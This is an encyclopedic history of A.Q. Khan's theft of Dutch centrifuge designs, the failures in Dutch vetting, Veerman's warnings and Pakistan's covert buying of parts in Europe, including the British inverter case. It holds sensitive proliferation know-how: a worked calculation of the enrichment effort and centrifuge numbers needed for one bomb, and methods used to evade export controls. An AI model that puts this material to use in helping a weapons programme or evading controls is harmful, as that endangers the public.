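# The A.Q. Khan network and the spread of stolen centrifuge and bomb designs

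## Gas centrifuges, URENCO and nuclear export rules in the 1970s

Abdul Qadeer Khan (1936–2021) was a Pakistani metallurgist who ran his country's main uranium-enrichment laboratory from 1976 to 2001. In the early 1970s he worked for FDO, an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam, where he copied secret designs for gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that slightly raise the share of uranium-235 in uranium gas. He left for Pakistan with the copies at the end of 1975. Engineers under his direction used the designs to build a plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad, which enriched the uranium for Pakistan's first nuclear weapons.

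From the late 1980s, Khan and a circle of private traders in Europe, Africa and Asia supplied the same technology to other governments. Iran received drawings and parts for the P-1 and later the P-2, Pakistan's first two centrifuge types. Libya received complete machines, parts for many more and a bomb design. North Korea also received centrifuges, though the dates and quantities remain uncertain. Iraq turned down an offer in 1990, apparently because its officials suspected a trap. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* (2005), Khan offered designs, parts and technical advice from one source, whereas earlier buyers had to collect pieces from separate middlemen and make them work together. President Pervez Musharraf denied that Pakistan's government was involved, but several experts the Council interviewed did not believe him.

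Most of the dates below come from *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), compiled for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, the year after Khan confessed. Laufer treated many of the transfers as suspected and used the word "reportedly" in those entries.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1972 | Khan starts work at FDO |
| 1974 | India explodes a nuclear device in May; in September Khan offers his services to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto |
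| 1975 | Pakistani officials begin buying centrifuge components in Europe in August; Khan leaves the Netherlands in December |
| 1976 | Bhutto gives Khan his own laboratory, later Khan Research Laboratories (KRL) |
| 1978 | Khan's laboratory enriches uranium for the first time |
| Mid-1980s | Pakistan has enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb |
| 1987 | Khan reportedly agrees to supply Iran |
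| 1989–1995 | Iran reportedly receives more than 2,000 components and sub-assemblies |
| 1997 | Libya begins to receive centrifuges; transfers to North Korea reportedly start at about this time |
| 2001 | Pakistan's government forces Khan to retire from KRL |
| 2001–2002 | Libya receives the bomb design |
| 2003 | Italian authorities seize centrifuge parts bound for Libya in October; Libya gives up its weapons programme in December |
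| 2004 | Khan confesses on television and Musharraf pardons him |

### How enrichment works

Mined uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, atoms of the same element with slightly different weights. Less than one percent of it is uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. Oelrich and Barzashka explain in *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* that power reactors typically need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and a bomb needs about 90 percent. By convention, uranium with 20 percent or more uranium-235 is called highly enriched uranium (HEU). Making HEU has historically been the hard part of getting a uranium bomb, because the simplest design is comparatively easy to build.

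The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to use their small difference in weight to separate them. Operators feed uranium hexafluoride gas into a spinning cylinder. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, and two streams come out, one slightly richer in uranium-235 and the other slightly poorer. A single machine achieves little enrichment and handles little gas, so engineers connect many of them in a cascade, in series to raise the level of enrichment and in parallel to raise the quantity.

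A fuel plant and a bomb plant can use the same centrifuges with different piping between them. Oelrich and Barzashka calculate that a plant sized to fuel one power reactor could make enough HEU for about twenty bombs a year. They also calculate that starting from stockpiled reactor fuel instead of natural uranium would cut the time to bomb material by more than 65 percent. Enrichment works by removing uranium-238, and most of what must be removed to reach 90 percent uranium-235 is already gone at 4 percent, the level used in reactor fuel. Natural uranium contains about 140 kilograms of uranium-238 for each kilogram of uranium-235, while uranium enriched to 4 percent contains 24.

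Engineers measure this effort in separative work units (SWU). Eurostat's *Separative work unit (SWU)* (2021) defines the unit as the standard measure of the effort required to separate uranium isotopes. It has the dimensions of mass, in kilograms, and is not a quantity of energy. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, give the formula. Each stream has a "value" per kilogram that depends on its share of uranium-235, x:

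V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

Separative work is the value of the product plus the value of the waste, minus the value of the feed, with each value multiplied by the mass of that material.

Producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 93 percent from natural uranium at 0.711 percent, with waste at 0.3 percent, requires about 225.5 kilograms of feed and leaves 224.5 kilograms of waste. The values per kilogram are about 2.22 for the product, 5.77 for the waste and 4.87 for the feed. Multiplying each by its mass and subtracting the feed total from the other two gives almost exactly 200 SWU. Twenty-five kilograms, roughly the amount that inspectors count as enough for one bomb, therefore takes about 5,000 SWU and 5.6 tonnes of natural uranium. If each centrifuge does 2 SWU a year, a round figure for an early design, 2,500 centrifuges could produce that amount in one year and 1,250 could do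 so in two. A real plant would need more, since machines break and no cascade is perfectly efficient.

A plant of that size is easy to overlook. The older method, gaseous diffusion, pushes the gas through porous barriers. Each pass enriches the gas so little that thousands are needed, and the gas must be recompressed after every one. Diffusion plants were therefore enormous, and the Manhattan Project built the first American one among the hydroelectric dams of Tennessee to get enough electricity. Wood and colleagues estimate that a centrifuge plant uses about as much power per square metre as a food-service building, and that a diffusion plant uses some sixty times more. Oelrich and Barzashka put the saving lower, at up to nine-tenths of a diffusion plant's power, but also conclude that a centrifuge plant looks like any other light industry from outside. Centrifuge plants leak so little gas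 that air sampling is not a practical way to find one at an unknown location.

### American warnings, 1959–1965

American officials understood much of this before Khan finished school in Europe. The Manhattan Project had dropped the centrifuge because the machines kept breaking down. After the war Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner in the Soviet Union, helped develop a simpler, more reliable one. In 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, hired him to reproduce it at the University of Virginia. Meanwhile, West German and Dutch engineers were working on centrifuges for commercial use, without secrecy.

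The declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) show that the gas centrifuge alarmed the AEC. In December 1959 its director of classification, C. L. Marshall, worried that an "unfriendly nation" such as China might one day get the technology on the open market. In February 1960 a colleague, Algie Wells, told the State Department that 20 to 30 countries had the skills to develop it. That same month, analysts at Union Carbide, an AEC contractor, concluded that a small secret plant producing enough enriched uranium for a few weapons "would not be too difficult" to build. They sorted countries into three classes by industrial development and estimated how long each class would take to build one. They revised these estimates in 1964.

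| Class of country | 1960 estimate | 1964, unaided | 1964, with knowledge of American work |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: advanced (West Germany, Sweden) | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Y: intermediate (Brazil, Israel) | 6.5 years | about 9 years | about 7 years |
| Z: little industry (Egypt) | 8 years, with help from a class X country | not possible | about 9 years, with technical advisers and imported equipment |

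Estimates of how long unaided countries would need grew longer after Union Carbide had built centrifuges and a working cascade. Government censors have removed too much of the 1964 study for readers to tell why. Union Carbide's experience could also support shorter estimates, since a team of no more than fifteen people had mastered the centrifuge and run a cascade within fifteen months.

Pakistan was one of the examples of class Z in 1964. Khan returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975, and the country had enough HEU for a bomb by the mid-1980s. That is close to the nine years that the analysts allowed, though the match may be luck. Their list of requirements is better supported, because Khan brought the knowledge and acted as the adviser, and European companies sold the equipment.

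Listing advisers separately from knowledge made sense because drawings and manuals do not convey tacit knowledge, or practical skill. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes it as the "how" of nuclear design and fabrication. Running a cascade of connected centrifuges takes this kind of skill. In 1960 Union Carbide's analysts knew of nobody who had successfully run even two connected centrifuges, and they expected countries to spend much of their time on that problem. Building the centrifuge itself also takes practical skill. Wood and colleagues report that Iraq's secret programme, which began in 1987, floundered until several disaffected German engineers helped it to build and test a modified version of an old URENCO design.

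Sources disagree about how high this barrier is. Kemp, drawing on the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries, argues that nearly all states could make a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. A presentation titled *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* argues that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea lacked the ability to make centrifuges and concentrated on illicit buying abroad. They could both be partly right, because a government in a hurry will buy what it could have learned to make. If Kemp is right, Khan's theft saved Pakistan some years, whereas on the other view it gave Pakistan a capability it could not otherwise have had.

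### URENCO and the Treaty of Almelo

The AEC turned to secrecy, and by 1965 it had informal understandings with the Dutch and West German governments to keep centrifuge work classified, although the Germans resisted formalising them. Those two governments and Britain made a binding arrangement when they decided to pool their programmes and sell reactor fuel together. Their ministers signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970, and it entered into force on 19 July 1971. The URENCO consortium grew out of this treaty.

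The UK Government's published text, *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971), provided for jointly owned companies in which each country could hold an equal interest. A Joint Committee with one representative from each government oversaw them. It decided unanimously, so any of the three could block a transfer of information, a licence or an export of equipment outside their territories. The governments promised that nothing from the collaboration would help a state without nuclear weapons to acquire them, and that the companies would not make weapon-grade uranium for bombs. The first stage of construction was to reach 350 tonnes of separative work a year (350,000 SWU), seventy times the amount in the one-bomb example.

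An annex on security set common rules for classified material. Documents travelled between countries by diplomatic bag or another agreed secure route. Visitors to restricted areas needed written accreditation, sent in advance, that specified what they could see. If secrets went missing, the country where it happened was alone in charge of the investigation and any prosecution.

These rules were strictest where material or people crossed a border. The annex had no separate provision for employees or subcontractors. Each government handled them under its own security system, subject to agreed minimum standards. Khan worked for FDO, a subcontractor of URENCO's Dutch partner.

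### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the first trigger list

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force on 5 March 1970, the day after the signing at Almelo. Countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons for the time being but promised to disarm eventually. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology, and accepted safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under safeguards, inspectors visit nuclear plants, check operating records and use seals and cameras to confirm that no material has gone missing.

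In the 1970s this inspection system dealt with sites that governments had declared. It offered little protection against undeclared plants, which centrifuges made practical. Even at declared sites, inspectors were meant to warn governments in time for them to act, but Wood and colleagues point out that a cascade making reactor fuel can begin converting it to HEU within days. Pakistan, like India, had not signed the NPT, so it had no duty under the treaty to put all its nuclear plants under inspection.

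Article III of the NPT bars members from supplying nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards. The same condition applies to equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or processing nuclear material, but the article does not specify which equipment. A group of exporting countries, known as the Zangger Committee after its Swiss chairman, agreed on a list. Ten governments sent it to the IAEA on 22 August 1974, three months after India's nuclear test, and the agency published it as *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974). It became known as the trigger list because exporting any item on it triggered a demand for safeguards. Buyers outside the NPT also had to agree not to use the material in explosives, and any re-export had to carry the same conditions.

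The list covered reactors in detail, with separate entries for pressure vessels, control rods, fuel-loading machines and several kinds of tube. It had one line on enrichment, which covered equipment "especially designed or prepared for the separation of isotopes of uranium". Under an explanatory note, this included "each of the major items of equipment", but neither the line nor the note mentioned centrifuges.

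An official could use that text to stop a finished centrifuge, but he had much less basis for stopping a shipment of metal tubes, bearings or inverters, the electronic power supplies that control a motor's speed. Many such items were dual-use goods, with both industrial and nuclear buyers, and a seller could say in good faith that he had not designed them for enrichment. Front companies, which hide the real buyer or recipient, made these shipments even harder to judge. Laufer puts the number of parts in a P-2 centrifuge at around 100, so Libya's later order for 10,000 machines meant about a million parts. These could come from factories in different countries and be assembled after they reached the customer.

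Each government could be stricter than the list required, because it kept the right to interpret the list for itself and to demand safeguards on items that were not on it. But using that right meant stopping a sale because of a suspicion about the buyer that an exporter could rarely confirm, and a competitor abroad might then make the sale instead.

Within a year, in August 1975, an official at Pakistan's embassy in Belgium approached a Dutch company about inverters, and a few years later Pakistan obtained more of them from a British factory. International measures aimed at private dealers and at shipments already under way came much later, with the Proliferation Security Initiative of 2003 and UN Resolution 1540 of 2004. The trigger list changed sooner. In January 1984, member governments began writing to the IAEA (1984) that advances in technology made it desirable to clarify the parts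 dealing with gas centrifuges. By then, Khan's laboratory had been enriching uranium for almost six years.

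## The theft of centrifuge designs in the Netherlands, 1972–1975

Khan moved to Europe in 1961, studied in West Berlin and Delft, and finished a doctorate in metallurgical engineering at Leuven, Belgium, in 1972. That May he joined FDO, which belonged to the Dutch industrial group VMF-Stork and did research for Ultra Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), the Dutch partner in URENCO. His job was to help strengthen the metal parts of centrifuges.

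Khan's security check was light. Time's 1979 article *How another country is joining the nuclear club* reports that he simply filled in a questionnaire. He claimed that he would soon become a Dutch citizen and gave his South African wife's nationality as Dutch, and the authorities cleared him. A fuller check might not have gone much better, because Dutch vetting focused on other dangers. Papers from the 1974–1975 session of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, list what investigators considered, starting with support for activities dangerous to the state and membership of suspect organisations. Nothing published about Khan suggests that he would have failed on either count in 1972.

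### Access and copying

Khan first visited UCN's enrichment plant at Almelo on 8 May 1972, within a week of starting work. Laufer notes that Khan had no official clearance for the plant but went there many times with his employers' consent.

A team of Dutch officials investigated Khan in the summer of 1979 and concluded in a secret report that he had been able to gather all of FDO's knowledge of centrifuge technology. Argos' *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie* (2005), a press release from a Dutch radio programme, contains extracts from the report. When the laboratory needed English versions of some reports on manufacturing, Khan volunteered his wife as translator and took the classified reports home. FDO's head of personnel, who was also its security inspector, listed these reports for the investigators four years later.

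Late in 1974 UCN asked Khan to translate some of its most sensitive papers, on the German G-1 and G-2 centrifuges, into Dutch. Laufer reports that Khan had unsupervised access to the papers for 16 days, while Time put his stay at Almelo at 17. Khan had written to Bhutto that September to offer his services. Laufer records no earlier contact between Khan and the Pakistani government.

In mid-1975 Khan asked Frits Veerman, FDO's technical photographer, to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. Veerman told officials about the request in September 1976, according to *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a memo by lawyers at the Dutch interior ministry.

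By then Khan had aroused suspicion. Time reported that staff at Almelo caught him reading secret documents outside his translation work and had him sent back to a department in Amsterdam that had no dealings with the plant. Laufer dates his transfer away from enrichment work to October 1975, almost a year after the translations, and links it to growing official concern. Khan had reportedly asked suspicious questions at a nuclear trade show in Switzerland. Both accounts could be right if staff at Almelo had him sent away in 1974 and FDO changed his duties only in 1975.

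Khan left for Pakistan on 15 December 1975 with copied drawings of centrifuges and other components. FDO listed him as an employee until March 1976.

### Designs, suppliers and experience

Besides the drawings, Khan had contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials, and more than three years of experience in a working centrifuge programme. The supplier list probably mattered most, though the evidence is not conclusive.

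A Dutch official told Time that Khan had compiled the list of companies from the German papers he was translating and had passed it to Islamabad, where officials turned it into a shopping list. The timing fits, since Pakistani officials began buying in Europe four months before Khan left. Laufer, too, considers knowledge of the companies a more important foundation for the later network than knowledge of the technology. The companies had already worked out how to make difficult parts, so Pakistan could buy the parts without first acquiring the tacit knowledge needed to make them.

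The list would have been much less useful without the drawings, since a buyer has to specify what he wants. Khan's laboratory had working P-1 prototypes in 1978, less than two and a half years after his return, and it probably could not have built them that quickly without existing designs. Nobody has measured how much time the drawings and the list each saved Pakistan.

The experience Khan gained at FDO is harder to assess. FDO's summary of his assignments included research on metals, work related to the centrifuge's drive and tests of welds in cascade piping, but none of the assignments that Argos quoted involved running a cascade. The job also gave him useful contacts, since the piping work involved visits from Henk Slebos, who later became one of his main suppliers.

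Khan's requests after he left the Netherlands also suggest that he still lacked some information. In 1976 his brother and another man asked Veerman how to set a camera, and Veerman gathered that they were interested in the centrifuge project. They offered him a free trip to Pakistan. In 1977 Khan himself wrote to ask for photographs of secret material. The only Dutch prosecution of Khan concerned letters asking a former colleague for details of centrifuge components. He was convicted, but an appeal court annulled the conviction.

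### The ancestry of the P-1 and P-2

The P-2 is agreed to be Pakistan's version of the German G-2, one of the two machines in the documents that Khan translated. There is more disagreement about the origin of the P-1. Laufer traces it to the other German machine, the G-1, as the IAEA had done in a footnote to its February 2004 report on Libya's programme.

In January 2005 Mark Hibbs, a reporter for the trade publication Nuclear Fuel, argued instead that the P-1 drew on the 4-M, a newer Dutch machine still under development while Khan was at FDO. *More advanced Dutch Urenco nuclear technology leaked to Pakistan, Iran and Libya* (2005), by the Dutch Campaign Against Arms Trade, summarises his case. A senior official who had worked on the Iranian and Libyan investigations told Nuclear Fuel that neither programme had any connection with the G-1. He said it was a mistake to equate the P-1 with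 the G-1 and considered the "fingerprints" Dutch. Some details of the P-1, including the number of segments in its rotor tube, also resembled those of the 4-M.

The answer mattered in The Hague because the Dutch government had maintained that Khan took only outdated technology. In 2004 the foreign minister, Ben Bot, told parliament that the government had nothing to add to its published report on the affair. He also called the centrifuges found in Iran and Libya an "old Urenco design".

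Khan's access to parts of the 4-M project is well documented, but it does not prove that he left with a complete design. The assignments that FDO listed for him included translating 4-M manufacturing reports from 1975 and doing metallurgical research for the same machine. The 1979 investigators had written only that he could have seen the drawings, but Argos later treated his acquisition of the technology as certain.

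The claim that the P-1 descends from the 4-M has weaker support, mainly an unnamed official's account and a resemblance between parts. The Dutch Campaign Against Arms Trade itself asked whether somebody other than Khan could have leaked the design. Laufer published his chronology eight months after the Nuclear Fuel article and still named the G-1. Pakistan's engineers may also have combined features of several machines, in which case the P-1 has no single ancestor. The Dutch case looks somewhat stronger, because it comes from someone who had worked on the centrifuge investigations and because FDO's records show that Khan was in the right place.

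### Frits Veerman's warnings

Veerman reported his suspicions several times. The ministry's lawyers accepted the following sequence of events, relying partly on an investigation by the Huis voor Klokkenluiders, the Dutch whistleblowers' authority.

| Date | What Veerman or FDO did |
|---|---|
| 1975 | Veerman telephones FDO's parent company anonymously and tells a director's secretary about a foreign colleague; he sees no action and calls again |
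| 1976 | He raises the matter with his supervisor in a car, cautiously, because he knows that the supervisor is on good terms with Khan |
| September 1976 | He gives the parent company's directors a detailed account, with an officer of the BVD, the Dutch security service, in the room |
| Mid-1977 | He shows FDO's management the letter in which Khan asks for photographs of secret material |
| October 1977 | FDO applies for permission to dismiss him, citing a shortage of work |
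| July 1978 | He loses his job |

According to the BVD's record of a July 1979 interview, Veerman said that when he showed the letter, a manager asked him several times to hand it over, then warned that it would endanger FDO if the police got hold of it and that it would be better to burn it. Veerman refused, and he gave the originals of Khan's letters to the BVD.

How much FDO could have prevented depends on whether Veerman named Khan in his anonymous calls, which the ministry's lawyers could not establish. In 1980 he told the police that he had warned his supervisors while Khan still worked at FDO. But the government's 1979 inquiry and the whistleblowers' authority both dated his first specific report to September 1976, nine months after Khan had left.

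In 1986 the National Ombudsman, who was judging the conduct of the security service (BVD), found that it had behaved properly and that Veerman's dismissal had no direct connection with the information he had given it. In July 2020 the whistleblowers' authority, which was judging his employer, FDO, found it plausible that FDO had dismissed him because of his reports, and recognised him as a whistleblower. Both findings can be true, because FDO could have punished Veerman for speaking up without any encouragement from the BVD.

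Veerman also believed that the state had intimidated him. A member of parliament wrote in *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the ‘Islamic’ nuclear bomb* (2016), an article on the Dutch Socialist Party's website, that the authorities had arrested Veerman and questioned him for three days in an Amsterdam prison. The surviving document is a summons for him to appear there as a witness on 16 February 1983 in the case against Khan and FDO. The criminal file has disappeared, so nobody can check how the hearing went.

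Veerman remembered about thirty visits from the BVD and the police. In 2021 lawyers at the Dutch interior ministry (BZK) found evidence of three BVD interviews, one in 1976 and two in 1979. They praised his vigilance but concluded that no government act had demonstrably harmed him and that he had no legal claim to compensation. Veerman had died that February, and his children took the complaint further. In CTIVD's *Beslissing inzake de klacht van [klager 1] en [klager 2]* (2023), the committee that oversees the Dutch intelligence services also counted three meetings, and various letters and telephone calls. It rejected the complaint but did not doubt that he had found the interviews intimidating.

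These findings have an obvious weakness, since they rely largely on the BVD's own file, which has no proper minutes of the 1976 interview. But a police record from June 1980 lists three or four BVD visits, and CTIVD found that Veerman asked the BVD in July 1979, between two of the interviews, whether it had a vacancy for a photographer. The lower number is probably right. Veerman's complaint against FDO is much better supported than his complaint against the state.

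### The Dutch inquiry

The government investigated the affair as a whole only after the German broadcaster ZDF reported on it in March 1979. Officials from several ministries formed a working group on 30 March and appointed an investigating team in June. The team interviewed 25 people in three weeks. It could not interview Khan's wife, who had left by the time investigators tried to reach her. According to minutes kept by the BVD, a long conversation with Khan's brother produced almost nothing new.

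The working group finished its report in October 1979. The government sent a version to the Dutch parliament on 29 February 1980 (Hansard, the British parliamentary record, 1980). Five ministries released the full text in December 2005, according to openresearch.amsterdam's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)*.

Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch website on the history of nuclear power, quotes the main conclusions of the public version of the working group's report. The working group could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed them to a foreign power. But it found it plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive enrichment knowledge through him, and that this had saved considerable time in setting up a pilot plant. The public version left out the 4-M entirely. WISE, an anti-nuclear group, later summarised the inquiry as finding that security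 at URENCO and FDO was lax and that Khan had smuggled out blueprints. The claim about the blueprints is firmer than the working group's published wording.

The facts that investigators gathered about vetting and access were more damaging than the published conclusions. The BVD was responsible for security, but FDO decided what Khan worked on and let him take reports home. FDO's security inspector also ran its personnel department, so the same person had to supply the project with staff and enforce security rules on them. Khan had no clearance to enter the plant where UCN gave him papers on German centrifuges. Each organisation could reasonably assume that another had vetted him.

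Responsibility was no clearer at higher levels of government. Veerman's detailed account reached the BVD in September 1976, but the ministries did not form a working group until a television report embarrassed them two and a half years later. Under the Almelo treaty, URENCO's other two governments had to wait for the Dutch to investigate. The Joint Committee of the three governments still had no Dutch report when it met in autumn 1979 (Hansard, 1979). In January 1980 a member of parliament, Tam Dalyell, asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had told Britain about the breach four years late. She replied that the working group had examined how far the Dutch administration understood the significance of Khan's activities (Hansard, 1980).

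The three partners then reviewed their security rules and applied them more strictly. When the Tweede Kamer debated the full report in January 2006, Karimi, a GroenLinks member who had requested its release, compared it to the script of a very bad spy film in which everything that could go wrong did. Van Baalen of the VVD replied that he had learned nothing new from it.

### Which safeguards would have stopped him

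A better background check in 1972 could have shown whether Khan's claim about his wife's nationality was false, and if it was, FDO might have turned him away. The check is unlikely to have revealed a plan to help Pakistan, since the first known sign of one is his letter to Bhutto more than two years later. Repeating the check after India's nuclear test might have done more, if investigators had asked about foreign loyalties as well as subversion.

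Admitting only citizens of the three partner countries would have kept Khan out. FDO evidently had no such rule. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, it emerged in 1987 that two Czechoslovak trainees might have had access to all of FDO's secret centrifuge research from 1968. The rule would also have excluded many honest foreign specialists, and it would not have stopped a Dutch accomplice.

Enforcing the existing clearance would have been easier and more effective. It would have kept Khan away from Almelo and from the German papers, which contained the G-2 design and, if Time's informant was right, the names of the suppliers. To protect the information FDO already held, the laboratory would also have had to divide its work so that a metallurgist saw only the components he was studying, which would have slowed down a small research team.

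A second person in the room during the translation work, a log of who borrowed which report and a ban on taking classified papers home would also have made copying on this scale much harder. Khan would still have had what he remembered, and he could have noted down a supplier's name far more quickly than he could copy a set of drawings.

Khan's colleagues noticed him, so detection was not the main failure. If Time is right, staff at Almelo caught him reading papers he had no reason to read. The response was to transfer him, which let him keep whatever he had already copied and gave him time to leave. Suspending him and searching his home in 1974 or early 1975 might have recovered the documents and would at least have shown the partners what was missing. Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* reports a claim by Ruud Lubbers, then economics minister and later prime minister, that the CIA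 had asked the Dutch to let Khan go. If that is true, better procedures at FDO would not have been enough.

Veerman had no protected way to report his suspicions and called a director's secretary. A protected channel could have limited the damage in 1975, but Khan had finished with the German papers before Veerman called anyone. Dirk van Delft, whose book on Veerman the ministry's lawyers cite, doubts that taking Veerman seriously would have stopped Khan, but thinks better intelligence work by the BVD might have.

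FDO also needed a rule for employees who left and did not come back. Its former lawyer recalled that prosecutors later investigated the company for sending parts to Khan in Pakistan, at his request, while he was supposedly there on holiday. If FDO had cut off contact as soon as he failed to return, it would have stopped those shipments and warned his former colleagues about the letters that followed.

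## How Pakistan bought centrifuge parts in Europe, 1976–1990

Khan returned to Pakistan with a list of nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan had little industry that could make centrifuge parts, and openly ordering complete centrifuges would have revealed their purpose to any exporter. KRL therefore bought the parts separately and assembled the machines itself. Many of the parts were dual-use goods, so the companies that sold them often broke no law.

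### Embassy buyers, traders and junk orders

Pakistan's planners set up a purchasing network and sent agents to the country's embassies to find equipment, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *tracking the technology*. The Nation's *Pakistan's Bomb* credits Khan himself with setting up the network, in which scientists and military officers worked under cover as diplomats and bought from hundreds of companies in at least twenty countries. Khan probably took over an existing operation, since Pakistani officials were buying in Europe before he left the Netherlands.

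A Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists review of the report *Nuclear Black Markets* also lists the use of front companies, false end users, friendly countries and Pakistanis living abroad. The buyers paid whatever it took to make a deal. Naming a false end user gave the manufacturer and customs officers an innocent explanation for the goods. The buyers also approached several manufacturers for the same item, so that a refusal from one would only delay them.

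Once supplier governments began to recognise these channels, after the late 1970s, the buyers also had to disguise their orders. Lewis (2005), in *KRL Junk Orders*, summarises what Mark Hibbs of Nuclear Fuel learned from officials and intelligence documents. KRL ordered "large amounts of junk", in one government analyst's words, to hide the few things it wanted. In other cases, it began with a small order that mixed the parts it needed with similar parts it did not, then ordered only the needed parts after customs officers had let the first shipments through.

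Khan ordered rotor tubes, the spinning cylinders of a centrifuge, from selected German and Dutch companies. He asked for tubes of the length his machines required and, in the same order, for others slightly longer and shorter. An engineer might order several lengths to test which works best, but the officials knew of no such experiments in Pakistan at the time and saw no use for the extra tubes. KRL used similar methods to get ball bearings. If the officials were right, Khan was paying for a good deal of metal he did not need, and export controls were costing him money even when they failed to stop a shipment.

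Private traders were useful because a European manufacturer could deal with another European. Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman whom Khan knew from his time at FDO, claimed to have worked with "maybe even 1,000" European companies, according to research by Frank Slijper cited in the Bulletin. That may be an exaggeration, but it is ten times the length of the list Khan took home. Dutch courts later convicted Slebos of illegal exports.

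Some of the goods Slebos exported may have gone beyond Pakistan. Lewis (2006) discusses a shipment of unfinished bearing parts, and Slebos apparently did not deny exporting them. The parts fitted a Dutch centrifuge called the CNOR, and Lewis inferred that they were for re-export, probably to Libya or Iran.

Many manufacturers told themselves that if they refused an order, somebody else would take it. *Nuclear Black Markets* lists this fatalism and weak export controls among the factors that helped the network most. The reasoning was often correct for any one company. It also applied to governments, and British officials faced it when they tried to stop a sale of inverters in 1978.

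### The Emerson inverters

Emerson Industrial Controls of Swindon, the British arm of the American company Emerson Electric, sold the inverters. A centrifuge plant needs inverters, or something else, to control the speed of its motors. The website nonproarchive.com has published short summaries of the Foreign Office's files on the case, which show much of the argument inside the government.

British officials knew of Pakistan's interest before 1976. A Department of Energy letter, summarised in *Pages 185-186 from FCO 96/1077* (2023), refers to action that BNFL, the British partner in URENCO, had taken by 4 September 1975. Dutch officials noted Pakistan's approach to Emerson that October, on the margins of a meeting of URENCO's Security Working Party. Other accounts give later dates. The British government told Washington that it had learned of it in 1976, and a New York Times report from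 April 1979, summarised in *Pages 3-4 from FCO 96952* (2023), put the discovery in 1977.

Neither the Dutch nor the West Germans proposed doing anything more. The inverter model was unclassified, so they saw no reason to suspect a security breach in the Netherlands. Inverters also had many uses outside the nuclear industry, and officials did not yet regard Pakistan as a "sensitive" country, even though India had tested a nuclear device seventeen months earlier. By Laufer's account, FDO moved Khan away from enrichment work that same month. Khan did not leave for another two months. Anyone who knew about both him and the inverters would have had good reason to suspect a breach.

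The first sale, of inverters made by Emerson, went ahead in 1976. According to a British paper that Locke (1978) passed on in *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*, the inverters were supposedly for an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi. British officials had reasons to suspect that they were for a centrifuge plant but took no steps because they could find no legal power to prevent the export.

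In early 1978 Emerson received another enquiry from Pakistan. The specification had changed slightly, and technical experts in London now thought it more likely that the inverters were for centrifuges. An American and a West German company, which the British could not identify, were competing for the order. Officials believed this time they could amend the regulations before the goods left.

They asked Washington whether inverters were on the trigger list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a newer body of exporting governments. Locke, a State Department official, agreed that inverters might fall within the spirit of the list, if not the letter. He also told the British embassy that the United States had no information that Pakistan was working on centrifuges, though KRL enriched uranium for the first time that year.

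On 21 July 1978, Frank Allaun, the Labour MP for Salford East, asked in Parliament whether the government had considered a purchase of inverters by TEAM, a German company, for supply to Pakistan. According to Hansard, Tony Benn, the energy secretary, replied that it had, but that equipment specially designed for centrifuge plants had not been under export control at the time. Benn added that such equipment was now controlled. The control was of little use against an inverter that a seller could describe as ordinary industrial equipment.

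Five days later, Allaun named Emerson and asked whether the trade secretary, Edmund Dell, had approved its sales to Pakistan. Dell said he had not, and explained that the company would have needed a licence only if its goods had been on the control list.

Emerson had received the new order through an intermediary, Weargate Engineering Ltd. According to a news report in *Page 130 from FCO 372113*, the order was for 12 large inverters worth £1.25 million, and Emerson refused to give up the contract. In August 1978 a shipment from Emerson left the port of Tilbury for Pakistan. An official reply in *Page 9 from FCO 372113* (2023) described it as a common power supply system for industry and commerce, unrelated to the Weargate contract.

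Allaun raised this shipment again in July 1979, after a change of government. According to Hansard, he asked why the previous government had told him the shipment was not relevant to nuclear weapons, when it had since proved to be relevant. Cecil Parkinson, a trade minister, answered that he could not account for a decision by a member of the previous administration. Two days later, Allaun said that one-third of the order had gone to Pakistan before the government stopped it, and that the rest was finished and still in the factory. In the reply recorded in Hansard, Parkinson discussed the licensing rules and did not dispute either claim.

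Allaun's figure of one-third, which would be four inverters if he meant the Weargate order, is supported only by his word. But he was probably right that something important got through. Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* cites later accounts that the government acted too late to stop a shipment. More than seven months passed between the British paper of March 1978 and the ban.

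### Why Britain banned the sale

By the autumn, officials had little doubt that the inverters were for a centrifuge plant. They concluded, in an assessment summarised in *Page 43 from FCO 372113* (2023), that organisations linked to Pakistan's weapons programme were buying components for the plant and that Pakistan was covertly assembling it outside international safeguards. They were much less sure that a ban would help.

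One practical objection, raised in a letter in *Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023), was that inverters had many industrial uses, so officials would have to gather information about end uses and make many decisions. Several other countries also made inverters. Even if all the likely suppliers refused, the writer thought, the result might be a delay, and British companies would have broken contracts to achieve it.

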